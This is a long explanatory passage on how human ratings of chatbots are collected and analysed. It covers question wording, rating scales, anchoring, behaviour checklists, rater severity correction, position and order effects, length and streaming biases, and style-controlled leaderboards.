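A more basic objection is that raters can agree on the wrong thing, as they would if asked only which answer is longer. Li and colleagues concede that high agreement doesn't guarantee that workers read a question as intended. Their test partly guarded against this because they chose pairs in which the human speaker ought to win, so agreement also meant giving the expected answer. But a wording that made workers notice repetition would have done well on such pairs whatever quality the question was about, and it might do nothing to separate two fluent chatbots.

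Other researchers still adopted the winning questions. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reused them word for word because workers had agreed closely when answering them. Smith and colleagues adapted three of them for turn-by-turn comparisons and found that a chatbot's win rate hardly depended on which one they asked. Their main chatbot beat a version of itself that could give shorter replies on 63% of turns when workers chose the reply they preferred, 63% when they chose the more human one and 68% when they chose the more interesting one. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether workers had failed to distinguish the three questions or the three qualities tend to go together.

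Workers did distinguish between the qualities when they rated one chatbot at a time and saw all the questions side by side. Of the four chatbots, the version with shorter replies ranked first for engaging replies (71%) and last for interesting ones (35%). Showing the questions together may have helped, as Smith and colleagues suggest, but the switch to rating one chatbot at a time could also explain the result.

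Instructions can also influence workers unintentionally. Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, studied conversations about films in which trained assistants played a chatbot. More than half the sentences in the assistants' instructions contained a form of the word "like". The assistants used the word in 72% of their opening turns, and when they did, 58% of users repeated it in their first answer. In a controlled follow-up, crowdworkers imagined someone asking which films they "like", "love" or "prefer", and tended to answer with the same verb. The order of instructions mattered too. In conversations about booking cinema tickets, the film came up before the city 75% of the time when the instructions listed the film first, and 57% when they listed it last.

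These experiments are about writing conversations, so they apply most directly to evaluations in which workers chat with the bot before rating it. In those evaluations, the instructions influence what the chatbot has to respond to. Instructions could also affect the ratings in a similar way. If the only bad reply they show is a rude one, raters may look for rudeness and overlook a false statement, but Hansen and Søgaard didn't test this.

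### Fixed points and free numbers

Most rating scales have a few fixed points, usually five, and are often called Likert scales. They are quick to use, but raters differ over what a 3 means, and some avoid the ends of the scale. An alternative is magnitude estimation, in which raters choose their own numbers. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) describes a form in which a rater gives the first item any positive number and scores later items in proportion, so an item twice as good gets twice the number. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes another form, in which raters compare every item with one fixed example. Analysts usually take logarithms of the scores, which turns "twice as good" into a constant difference.

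The choice of scale can affect rankings even when the labels look similar. In a web search example from *Cheap IR Evaluation*, pooled free-number judgements agreed closely with older judgements on coarse scales. But the search system rankings based on these two sets of judgements had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.677, meaning that about 84% of pairs of systems were in the same order in both.

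Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, compared four ways of rating chatbot replies. They trained three small chatbots on Reddit discussions and collected one reply from each chatbot for each of 50 conversations. Four groups of 40 Mechanical Turk workers judged the replies. One group used a six-point scale, and another ranked the three replies from best to worst. The other two typed numbers to score the replies after seeing a reference reply, written by a Reddit user, and its score. The reference score was always 100 for one of these groups and was calculated by a formula for the other.

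| Format | Consistency, readability | Consistency, coherence | Correlation between the two qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Free numbers, reference always 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Free numbers, reference scored by formula | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Consistency here is an intraclass correlation that does not count constant offsets between raters as disagreement. Counting them lowered the figure for readability on the six-point scale from 0.75 to 0.59, because workers ranked the replies similarly but used different parts of the scale.

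Santhanam and Shaikh concluded that ratings are more reliable when workers can choose any number than when they pick from a fixed scale. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) makes a similar case for RankME, in which workers score several texts relative to one another. But every group in Santhanam and Shaikh's chatbot experiment that could choose any number also saw a reference reply, so the reference may have produced the agreement among workers.

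### A reference reply worth 100

Santhanam and colleagues tested that possibility the next year with 77 Mechanical Turk workers, who all rated the replies to 50 conversations by typing any number they chose. The two-by-two design varied whether workers saw the human-written reference reply with a score of 100, and whether they answered the questions about readability and coherence on one screen or on separate screens.

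| Screen layout | Reference shown | Workers | Mean rating | Consistency, readability | Consistency, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions together | No | 18 | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Both questions together | Yes | 22 | 72.94 | 0.921 | 0.855 |
| Separate screens | No | 18 | 61.25 | 0.874 | 0.151 |
| Separate screens | Yes | 19 | 69.02 | 0.835 | 0.727 |

The anchor raised the mean in both layouts and raised consistency in three of the four comparisons. Consistency fell slightly in the fourth, readability on separate screens. The largest gain was for coherence on separate screens, but it started from a strangely low figure. Without an anchor, consistency for coherence was 0.76 when both questions shared a screen and 0.151 when they were on separate screens. Splitting the screen doesn't obviously explain such a large drop, but a few unusual workers could, since each group had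 only 18 people.

The coefficients also describe the average of a whole group's ratings. The paper gives −0.88 for one subgroup of seven workers, but the coefficient for a single rater can't go below −0.17 in a group of that size. Individual workers remained unreliable even with the anchor. By the usual conversion, the single-rater coefficient rises from about 0.14 to 0.35 for readability on one screen, and from about 0.01 to 0.12 for coherence on separate screens.

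The higher means with the anchor come almost entirely from a few slow workers. Among people who answered both questions on one screen and finished faster than average, the mean was 71.19 without the anchor and 73.53 with it. The seven slower workers without the anchor averaged 39.65, while the eleven slower workers with it averaged 72.35. (The paper gives the subgroup sizes both ways round, but only these reproduce the overall mean.) The pattern was similar on separate screens, where the slower groups had only four and five people. Perhaps the anchor affects people who take time to study it, or a few workers in the unanchored groups may have preferred small numbers.

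### Why anchored raters agree

Agreement between raters usually counts in favour of a rating method, but an anchor can increase agreement just by pulling every score towards the same number, whatever the raters think of the reply. Suppose one rater gives two replies 40 and 60, another gives them 70 and 90, and an anchor then moves every score halfway to 100. The first rater's scores become 70 and 80, and the second's become 85 and 95. The difference between the raters falls from 30 points to 15, but the difference between the replies also halves, from 20 points to 10, so the scores separate good replies from bad ones no better than before.

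Pulling ratings closer together evenly shrinks the differences between replies and the rest of the variation by the same proportion, so the intraclass correlation hardly changes. A rise from 0.74 to 0.921 must therefore have another cause.

The anchor may have helped legitimately, by removing random error without changing workers' opinions. On a scale with no fixed points, workers can lose track of what their own numbers mean, and a reply set at 100 gives them a reference for comparison.

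Workers may instead have scored replies by how closely they resembled the reference. Each conversation had its own reference, so workers who did this would have given higher scores to the same replies, which would have raised agreement. But a good reply in open conversation can look nothing like what one Reddit user wrote, so scoring by resemblance would systematically favour chatbots that write like the reference.

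Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the numerical anchor from that of the textual one, because the anchored workers saw both. In the 2019 experiment, one group's reference value changed from one conversation to the next, while another group's was always 100. If workers had mainly followed the number, the changing value should have moved all their ratings up and down together, making them more consistent. Ratings were less consistent in that group, which suggests that the text or the steady unit mattered more than the number, though the two groups contained different people.

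The correlations in the last column of the 2019 results raise doubts about validity. A fluent reply on the wrong subject should score high for readability and low for coherence. But when workers saw a reference reply, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.79 or 0.77, compared with 0.10 on the six-point scale. Workers may have been making one overall comparison and entering it twice. Santhanam and Shaikh suspected anchoring. Another possibility is that some workers prefer large numbers and use them for both questions, which alone would produce a correlation if the analysis pooled all workers. The ranking group saw no number, and its correlation was still 0.50.

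Researchers could settle much of this by planting replies with known faults, such as fluent sentences on the wrong subject. A helpful anchor should widen the gap in coherence ratings between these and good replies. Researchers could then show some workers only the anchor's number and others only its text to find out which part helps.

The concern extends beyond anchors. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of how to get repeatable rankings of translation systems, warns that reducing a ranking's variance could move it away from the true ranking. *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (2018) reports that, in tests on search results, ordinary biases in judgement damaged both the labels and the system rankings without any cheating.

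Both anchoring experiments used weak chatbots from before 2020, so a human-written comment was a high standard. Current chatbots would often write something better than a typical Reddit comment. The instructions allow a worker to rate such a reply 130, but anchoring towards 100 would now lower the ratings of good replies.

### Checklists of behaviours

With a checklist, workers answer narrow questions about what a reply did instead of rating how good it was. Developers can act on the answers more easily than on an average rating of, say, 3.2. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) presents ABC-Eval, a method in which workers mark every chatbot reply in a conversation for the presence or absence of 16 behaviours, such as contradicting itself, getting a fact wrong or ignoring what the user had just said. In an example from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue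 Analysis* (2023), the first of three replies is marked for an incorrect fact and the third for self-contradiction.

Narrow questions still need careful definitions. The instructions for the "antisocial" label list what counts, such as clear insults, and what doesn't, such as arguing in good faith. For replies that are hard to judge, the test is whether most people would find the reply shockingly inappropriate.

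Finch and colleagues reached their final design through pilots. In the first, students had to keep track of four to nine labels at once, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18. In the second, with one to four labels at a time, it was 0.49. Part of the rise came from a higher proportion of graduate students in the second group, but among graduate students alone, alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50.

The main study covered 400 conversations of about 30 turns between students and four chatbots of the time. Paid workers applied the checklist and, as separate tasks, rated each reply and each whole conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Workers agreed more on most of the checklist labels than on most of the ratings. Finch and colleagues also counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots differed significantly on each measure at the 5% level, using 32 conversations per chatbot. The table shows the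 most sensitive negative behaviour for each quality.

| Quality | Checklist behaviour | Checklist | Rating each reply | Rating the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Contradicts itself | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Information | Gets a fact wrong | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Emotional understanding | Lacks empathy | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Relevance | Ignores the user or goes off topic | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The checklist did well except on relevance, but its items varied in sensitivity. Marks for contradicting the user distinguished only one of the six pairs of chatbots. A sensitive item can also have little bearing on users' ratings. Factual errors distinguished all six pairs, but the chatbots' use of facts did little to predict how highly they were rated by the students who had talked to them. Common-sense errors were among the best predictors of those ratings, although they distinguished only two pairs.

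The higher agreement may be partly due to training rather than the yes-or-no format. Before starting a checklist task, workers labelled three practice conversations, saw where their answers differed from the researchers' and had to do well on the last one. Finch and colleagues describe no such training for the rating tasks. Training of this kind teaches workers how the researchers judge borderline cases, so it would probably raise agreement on a five-point scale too.

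Checklists are also slow. The final set of labels took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 19.9 for rating each reply and 2.8 for rating the whole conversation. Finch and colleagues think whole-conversation ratings are probably the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, and recommend the checklist for identifying a chatbot's strengths and weaknesses. A checklist from 2022 would need new items for current chatbots. Even the chatbots tested then almost never wrote anything offensive, and the "antisocial" label did not distinguish between the chatbots in any of the six pairs.

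### Strict and lenient raters

Raters who understand a question the same way can still differ in severity, meaning how low they tend to score. This doesn't bias comparisons between chatbots if every rater scores every chatbot equally often. But if some chatbots get a larger share of strict raters than others, differences in severity can reverse a ranking.

Suppose chatbot X deserves a 4 and chatbot Y deserves a 3.5, and each has 100 replies to rate. A strict rater, who always subtracts one point, scores 80 of X's replies and 20 of Y's, and an accurate rater scores the rest.

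| Chatbot | Strict rater | Accurate rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 (80 replies) | 4.0 (20 replies) | 3.2 |
| Y | 2.5 (20 replies) | 3.5 (80 replies) | 3.3 |

Y comes out ahead, although both raters think X is better, and more ratings in the same proportions wouldn't help.

A common remedy is to centre the scores by subtracting each rater's average. The strict rater's average is 2.9 and the accurate rater's is 3.6. After centring, the strict rater's scores become 0.1 for X and −0.4 for Y, and the accurate rater's become 0.4 for X and −0.1 for Y. X now averages 0.16 and Y averages −0.16. X correctly ranks above Y, but the gap is 0.32 when it should be 0.5.

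Centring removes only part of the difference in severity because a rater's average also depends on which chatbots that rater saw. The strict rater mostly saw the better chatbot, which raised that rater's average. As a result, the two raters' averages differ by only 0.7 points, although their severity differs by a full point.

The better method estimates the chatbots and the raters together:

score = chatbot's quality + rater's bias + random error

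Both raters rated X half a point higher than Y, so only a gap of 0.5 between the chatbots combined with a gap of 1 between the raters fits all four numbers in the table exactly.

In real data, many raters score only a few conversations. Kulikov, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, handled this with a Bayesian version of the same equation. It starts from the assumption that most raters have little bias and revises that assumption as scores come in. In their model, the biases and the random errors both have a standard deviation of one point. If a chatbot's quality were known to be 3 and a new rater gave it a 2, the model would attribute half of the shortfall to the rater's bias and half to chance. After five such scores from the same rater, it would attribute five-sixths of the shortfall to bias.

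Kulikov and colleagues applied this to 201 conversations that 41 raters had scored from 1 to 4. The chatbots all used the same language model and differed only in how they searched for a reply. Greedy search picks the most likely next word at each step, beam search tracks several candidate replies at once, and iterative beam search repeats beam search to find more varied candidates.

| Conversation partner | Raw average | Calibrated score |
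|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.56 | 2.30 ± 0.24 |
| Beam search | 2.67 | 2.70 ± 0.27 |
| Iterative beam search | 2.80 | 2.67 ± 0.23 |
| Human | 3.62 | 3.37 ± 0.22 |

Calibration reversed the order of the two kinds of beam search, but they ended only 0.03 apart, far inside the uncertainty, so the reversal means little. Greedy search changed more, falling from 0.11 to 0.40 behind beam search, though even that isn't much bigger than the margins of error. These results show that the correction can matter, but the invented example is better evidence that it works, because nobody knows these chatbots' true quality. *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2019) used the same approach on a larger set of 1,516 conversations and 332 raters.

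The equation assumes that a strict rater lowers every score by the same amount. A rater who uses only 2, 3 and 4 breaks this assumption by scoring good and bad replies closer together. So does a rater who confuses two particular labels, an error that requires a confusion matrix to describe. The assumption also fails at the bottom of the scale, because even a strict rater can't score a reply below 1.

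No correction works if the raters don't score any of the same chatbots. If the strict rater had scored only X and the accurate one only Y, the evaluator would have a 3.0 and a 3.5 and couldn't tell whether X was worse or its rater was stricter. The Bayesian version would still give an estimate, but it would come from the starting assumptions.

The same thing can happen by accident when researchers test one chatbot on Monday and another on Tuesday. Smith and colleagues found that their ratings of single chatbots depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different workers were online. They therefore collected ratings for all four of their chatbots at the same time. It is safer still to have each rater rate every chatbot equally often. In the example, X would then average 3.5 and Y 3.0, giving the correct gap without statistical correction.

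## Side-by-side comparison, order, length and style

A strict rater and a lenient one can give two chatbots very different scores and still agree on which is better. In a pairwise comparison, raters give only that preference, so they don't need a shared idea of what a 3 means, and a rater's general strictness applies equally to both chatbots. But when two replies are side by side, raters see differences in length and layout before they read either one, and a confident reply can make a cautious one look weak.

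### What comparison gains and loses

The idea that people are better at comparing two things than at scoring one goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it with practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. They had a language model write documents for 30 legal tasks, using different prompts to produce three levels of quality. Lawyers either compared the documents in pairs or scored them one at a time against a rubric, a detailed list of criteria with points attached. The comparisons matched the intended quality order 66.9% of the time, while the rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time, barely better than chance. The comparisons also took less than half as long.

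The result depends on what made the documents differ. If the rubric gave no points for whatever the prompts had changed, no lawyer could have ranked the documents correctly by following it. And if the better documents were also longer, side-by-side comparison would have made the difference in length easier to notice too.

Side-by-side comparison also doesn't measure how good each chatbot is on its own. If two evenly matched chatbots improve or get worse by the same amount, the win rate stays at 50%.

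### Five protocols and four chatbots

In their 2022 experiment, Smith and colleagues ran five evaluation protocols on the same four related chatbots. The main chatbot had 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had to write at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply. The other three each differed from it in one way: one had no minimum reply length, one was a thirtieth of the size, and one had been trained on Reddit discussions but had no further training on dialogue.

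The table gives the main chatbot's win rate against each of the others. The ranges cover three questions: which chatbot workers preferred, which seemed more human and which was more interesting.

| Protocol | No minimum length | Smaller model | No dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies turn by turn | 74–84% | 49–55% | 85–93% |
| Comparing whole conversations with people | 77–85% | 56–61% | 54–70% |
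| Comparing whole conversations of a chatbot with itself | 73–83% | 55–57% | 61–66% |
| Rating each reply of one chatbot | 52–60% | 52–59% | 60–64% |
| Rating one chatbot's whole conversation | 58–65% | 60–66% | 70–73% |

When two chatbots differed only in minimum reply length, the one with longer replies won 73–85% of the time under the pairwise protocols and 52–65% under the others. Smith and colleagues think the side-by-side view made the difference in length more obvious.

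Part of the gap could instead come from how the win rates were calculated. To get win rates from single ratings, the researchers drew random pairs of ratings, one for each chatbot, and counted how often the main chatbot's was higher. The two ratings usually came from different people, so differences in how harshly they rated would have pulled the win rate towards 50%. But this would have happened in every column, and when the chatbots differed in size, rating whole conversations gave higher win rates than any pairwise protocol. Comparison therefore seems to have an advantage specific to length.

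The turn-by-turn figures also look more decisive than the individual choices behind them, because they count the conversations in which the main chatbot won more turns, leaving out the opening turn. Against the version with no minimum, workers preferred the main chatbot's reply on 67% of the later turns, but it won 74% of conversations. If the five turns were independent, a 67% chance of winning each would give it about 80% of conversations. Comparisons of whole conversations don't involve this counting and gave similar results, so the preference for the longer-winded chatbot doesn't depend on it.

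Turn-by-turn comparison was by far the most sensitive protocol when one chatbot lacked dialogue training. That chatbot's replies often made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that workers chatting with it noticed this at once because the reply was supposed to answer what they had just typed, while people reading a finished log could miss it.

No protocol came first in all three columns. The researchers also mixed turn-by-turn and whole-conversation comparisons in a ratio of one to five, but the mixture never beat the best single protocol.

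Smith and colleagues treated a higher win rate as a sign of a better protocol because they expected the main chatbot to be the best. That expectation is reasonable when the chatbots differ in dialogue training, but when they differ only in reply length, it assumes that longer replies are better. If workers just like longer text, a win rate of 85% shows that the protocol detects this bias well. The reasons workers typed don't show whether the longer replies were better. Workers who chose the longer reply often used words such as "detailed", and those who chose the shorter one used "simple", "short" and "direct". They evidently noticed length, but a reply can look detailed without containing much useful information.

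### Left and right

Order can affect labels in several ways, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Position bias is a preference for a reply because it appears on the left or right, or first or second. People don't always show this bias. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examines data with randomised positions, in which people chose the second reply almost exactly half the time, while three language-model judges chose it more often than the first. Individual raters may still have had opposite biases that cancelled out.

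The setting seems to matter, though. The preference for the left-hand answer that Arena corrected in May 2026 appeared in sessions that began as ordinary chats with one model. Visitors who came to chat and were then asked to judge may sometimes have read only the first answer.

To account for the effect of position, Arena added a constant to the log-odds of winning, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Even chances are 0 in log-odds, and the gap between two Bradley–Terry strengths is already in log-odds. If equally strong chatbots win 55% of the time on the left, the constant is about 0.20, and the fit subtracts it from the left-hand chatbot's log-odds so that the advantage of position isn't counted as strength.

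Evaluators who can choose the order can simply randomise it by tossing a coin for each comparison, or balance it by fixing in advance that each chatbot appears equally often on each side. In a study of 20 comparisons, coin tosses will split the positions 14 to 6 or worse about one time in nine. If a chatbot gains five percentage points on the left and loses five on the right, a 14–6 split shifts the result by two points. The standard error with so few votes is about 11 points, so randomising is usually good enough. Balancing takes no extra effort, however, and showing the same pair both ways round to different raters also reveals which items are close enough for position to matter.

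### The item before

A rater who has just read a terrible reply may be kinder to the next one, or may stay in a critical mood. Swapping left and right doesn't help with this, because the influence comes from the previous item. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested for it with a regression:

yₜ = β₀ + β₁yₜ₋₁ + β₂gₜ + random error

Here yₜ is the rater's label for the current item, yₜ₋₁ is the same rater's label for the previous item, and gₜ is the current item's true score, usually from experts. If raters respond only to the current item, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ means that a higher previous label raises the current one, an effect known as anchoring, while a negative β₁ means that it lowers the current one. A negative β₁ can arise because a good item makes the next one look worse, or because raters expect the answers to alternate and feel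 that a "yes" is due after a run of "no". The equation includes gₜ because good items may happen to follow good items, which would make neighbouring labels similar even if the previous label had no effect on the next.

With two possible labels, the same terms predict log-odds. Mathur and colleagues found a β₁ of −0.169 among reasonably accurate workers who judged whether one sentence followed from another, so a worker with a 50% chance of answering "yes" after a "no" would have a 46% chance after a "yes". For judging which of two events came first, β₁ was −0.567, which would lower the chance from 50% to 36%.

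The effect was in the opposite direction when workers scored machine translations on a 100-point slider. For good workers, β₁ was 0.030, and it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third, which suggests that they were still settling on a scale at the start. A few practice items, with their scores discarded, might therefore help. For workers who had failed the quality checks, β₁ was much larger, at 0.192, and did not fall during the batch.

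Mathur and colleagues found that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher when they followed a good translation than when they followed a bad one, which could be enough to change a ranking. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because the workers had all seen the translations in the same order.

The two estimates don't agree well, since a β₁ of 0.030 would produce a gap of only about 0.07. One possible reason is that the gap isn't adjusted for the current item's true quality, so some of it may come from good translations that happened to follow other good ones. The regression may also understate the influence, because its "true" scores for translations were averages from workers who had seen the same order, and those averages already included any shift the workers shared.

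Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker the items in a separately randomised order. Each item then follows different items for different workers, so the previous item's influence on the rating becomes random error and averages out. Their tasks did not involve chatbots, but any evaluation that shows all raters the same items in the same order has the same weakness. Pairwise comparison may also be affected, since a rater who has picked the left-hand reply four times in a row may feel that the right-hand one is due.

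### Early and late turns

The order of turns in a conversation matters when a rater has to give the whole conversation a single rating. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when early impressions count for more and a recency effect when late ones do. Smith and colleagues looked for these effects in the protocols where workers marked every reply and then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. They used a regression to predict the final rating from the marks on the six turns and found that later turns generally had more weight.

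Recency would penalise a chatbot that finished badly more than one that started badly, even if their replies were equally good on average. It would also be hard to remove, because these workers had already labelled each turn before the whole conversation, which might be expected to even out the weights.

The pattern has other possible explanations. Opening turns are mostly greetings, which reveal little about a chatbot, so careful raters might reasonably give them less weight. Workers also marked the last reply just before giving the final rating, so a passing mood would affect both. A cleaner test would place the same poor reply early in some conversations and late in others.

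The first turn was also unusual in the turn-by-turn comparisons. The main chatbot won only 26–31% of first turns against the smaller model, apparently because it began with "Hi" or "Hello" less often. Smith and colleagues excluded first turns when comparing protocols because this separated the chatbots better. Evaluators who choose which turns to exclude after seeing the results may exaggerate the lead of the chatbot they expected to win, so it is safer to choose in advance.

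### Preferences for length and tone

Raters still favour long replies when the chatbots being compared are much stronger. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that a reply 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time on its voting platform, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. People chose the longer reply in 60.2% of the comparisons in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of language-model judges.

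Favouring longer replies isn't always inattention, because some people ask for them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI replies with what they reward in their ratings. Length had the most weight in the ratings, although it wasn't in the survey of values. In written comments, 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed replies at least once, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Participants who leaned towards asking for shorter replies in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. A rater's preference about length is noise only if the evaluation is meant to measure something else, such as accuracy.

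Expertise may weaken such preferences. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) analyses 10,000 comparisons, each labelled by two experts and two non-experts. Both groups tended to favour the same stylistic traits, but the experts did so less strongly.

Long and short replies usually differ in other ways too, so such correlations can't isolate the effect of length. An experiment can change one feature at a time. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people judged pairs of replies that differed mainly in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, with 100 pairs for each feature. In one published example, most raters preferred specific technical details to a broad but superficial list, while models trained to predict human preferences chose the list. The raters in that example were the paper's own authors, because the vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge. They knew what the experiment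 was about, so ordinary voters might be less discerning.

Tone has a smaller and stranger effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too*, from April 2025, used a language model to sort replies into five tones. Very positive replies beat neutral ones about 64% of the time, and positive replies did so 59% of the time. Yet very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65%. The way the model sorted replies may explain this. LMArena's example of a very negative reply correctly and flatly tells a user that Egypt was never transported across the Golden Gate Bridge. Voters may have rewarded replies like this for being right, regardless of tone. Emoji made almost no difference once LMArena controlled for length, formatting and tone.

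### Identical words, different votes

The clearest evidence that presentation affects votes comes from an experiment that varied how quickly answers appeared, without changing their wording. On compar:IA, a voting platform run by the French Ministry of Culture, two anonymous chatbots answer each question. From March 2026, when a chatbot had already answered the same opening question, the platform decided at random whether to generate a new answer or reuse the old one. New answers appeared gradually as the chatbot wrote them (streaming), while reused answers appeared in a fraction of a second.

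In *Worth the Wait*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found 265 texts that voters had seen both streamed and all at once. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes (those that weren't ties) when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. That is a fall of about 1.2 in log-odds, more than enough to reverse a clear preference.

Voters also called the same text less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect when it appeared at once. They criticized the content even though only the presentation differed. Asking raters to justify their choices, as Smith and colleagues did, therefore doesn't reliably show whether presentation influenced them.

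Chen and colleagues consider two explanations. Voters may give credit for work they can watch, or they may find text easier to follow when it appears at a readable pace and skim it when it appears all at once. The votes are consistent with both. Either way, a platform can avoid the problem by streaming its stored answers at the usual speed.

In a French study of 324,029 conversations, streamed answers gained no detectable advantage when users waited longer for them. Doubling the wait could have raised an answer's chance of winning by at most about 1.4 percentage points. Scale AI, by contrast, had found that users preferred replies that took longer to load, and suggested that they associate a wait with careful thinking. It also warned that an unmeasured factor might explain the pattern. The French result makes that more likely because it relies on delays caused by busy servers, whereas slow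 replies on Scale AI's platform often came from models that had spent longer reasoning.

### Style-controlled rankings

A voting platform can't make chatbots write answers of equal length, but it can estimate how much length helps and subtract that from the scores. This is style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter* (2024) introduced it to Chatbot Arena by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

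P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz))

As before, a and b are the chatbots' strengths. The new quantity z is the difference in length between the two replies, which LMSYS divides by their combined length and then rescales. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens than between replies of 500 and 520. The coefficient γ is how much voters reward each unit of z. Headings, bold text and lists each get a similar term. LMSYS then fits the strengths and style effects together, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable.

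Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in 62% of votes, which is about 0.49 in log-odds. If the length coefficient γ is 0.25 and A's replies are always two units longer than B's, length contributes 2 × 0.25 = 0.50. That accounts for A's whole lead, so the fitted model estimates nearly equal strengths for the two chatbots and predicts an even split of votes when their replies are the same length.

In LMSYS's own data, the coefficient γ was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for the formatting terms. When LMSYS controlled only for formatting, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long replies tend to contain more lists and the list term then included part of the effect of length. Controlling for both length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed 1st, but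 Grok-2 fell from a shared 2nd place to 5th.

Scale AI's 2025 ranking shifted similarly when the company controlled for length or formatting. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tended to write long answers, fell from 5th to 10th with the length control alone. OpenAI's o3, which often answered without formatting, rose from 9th to 5th with the formatting control alone.

### When length carries information

Style control may penalize useful content, since some answers are longer because they contain more. A step-by-step explanation takes more words than a bare result and is often better. The fit uses the same γ for every chatbot, so it deducts as much from one that writes useful explanations as from one that pads. LMSYS acknowledged this in 2024, and the platform's current documentation, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, repeats the warning that length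 and quality may be correlated for reasons the analysis doesn't capture.

Scale AI's control for loading time may be an example of such overcorrection. It moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning from 2nd to 7th. If longer waits don't themselves win votes, as the French data suggest, some of that drop may have come from penalizing the model for answers that reasoning had improved.

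Style control is easier to defend when it is meant only to estimate which chatbot voters would prefer if the replies were equally long. In the invented example, if half the effect of length came from useful content, the fair deduction would be 0.25 instead of 0.50, and A's win rate should be about 56%. That lies between the controlled figure of 50% and the uncontrolled figure of 62%, so the two figures give a range. Style control also discourages developers from making a chatbot wordier to climb the ranking, because padding should bring little or no advantage once length is controlled for.

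Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without the style correction, so readers can see how far a chatbot's rank depends on it. In August 2025 it made the uncontrolled version the default for search, after noticing that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. An estimate of γ from one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another. To find out how much of γ reflects useful content, researchers would need to vary length while holding the information constant. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

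## Differences between groups of raters

Style control fits one length coefficient for all voters, as if everyone rewarded long answers equally. If some groups reward them more than others, a chatbot's rank also depends on who votes.

Rater bias is a stable tendency of a person or group to label in a particular direction, such as a strict rater's severity. A group is biased when its members share a tendency that other raters lack, for instance if older raters call more replies unsafe than younger raters do.

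Carelessness and ambiguity also produce disagreement, but in other ways. Someone who clicks at random will contradict their own labels a week later, and someone who marks everything "safe" will do so whatever the conversation contains. Ambiguity belongs to the item, so it divides people inside every group. To find a group bias, researchers therefore compare how well members agree with each other and how well they agree with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turn this into a ratio:

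group association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A group's shared outlook can be measured with a ratio. The numerator is Krippendorff's alpha, calculated within the group, and the denominator is a similar measure that pairs each member with outsiders. Ambiguous items lower both, leaving the ratio near 1. A ratio above 1 suggests that the group shares an outlook. A ratio below 1 means that members agree with outsiders more than with each other, so the group label doesn't correspond to a common view.

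### Distortion or information

Some evaluators assume that each reply has one correct rating, so they treat differences between groups as errors. For example, a reply that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug is unsafe whoever reads it, and a group that misses the danger has made a mistake that training, clearer rules or expert raters might fix. Others think an evaluation should record the difference. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) argues this for safety ratings. It uses the word "diversity" instead of "bias" because calling a difference a bias implies that someone should remove it, even when it shows how a chatbot will affect different users.

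Each position suits a different kind of question. Whether a dose is dangerous doesn't depend on the rater, but an evaluator asking whether a joke is offensive has to decide whose reactions count, because the answer depends on who hears it.

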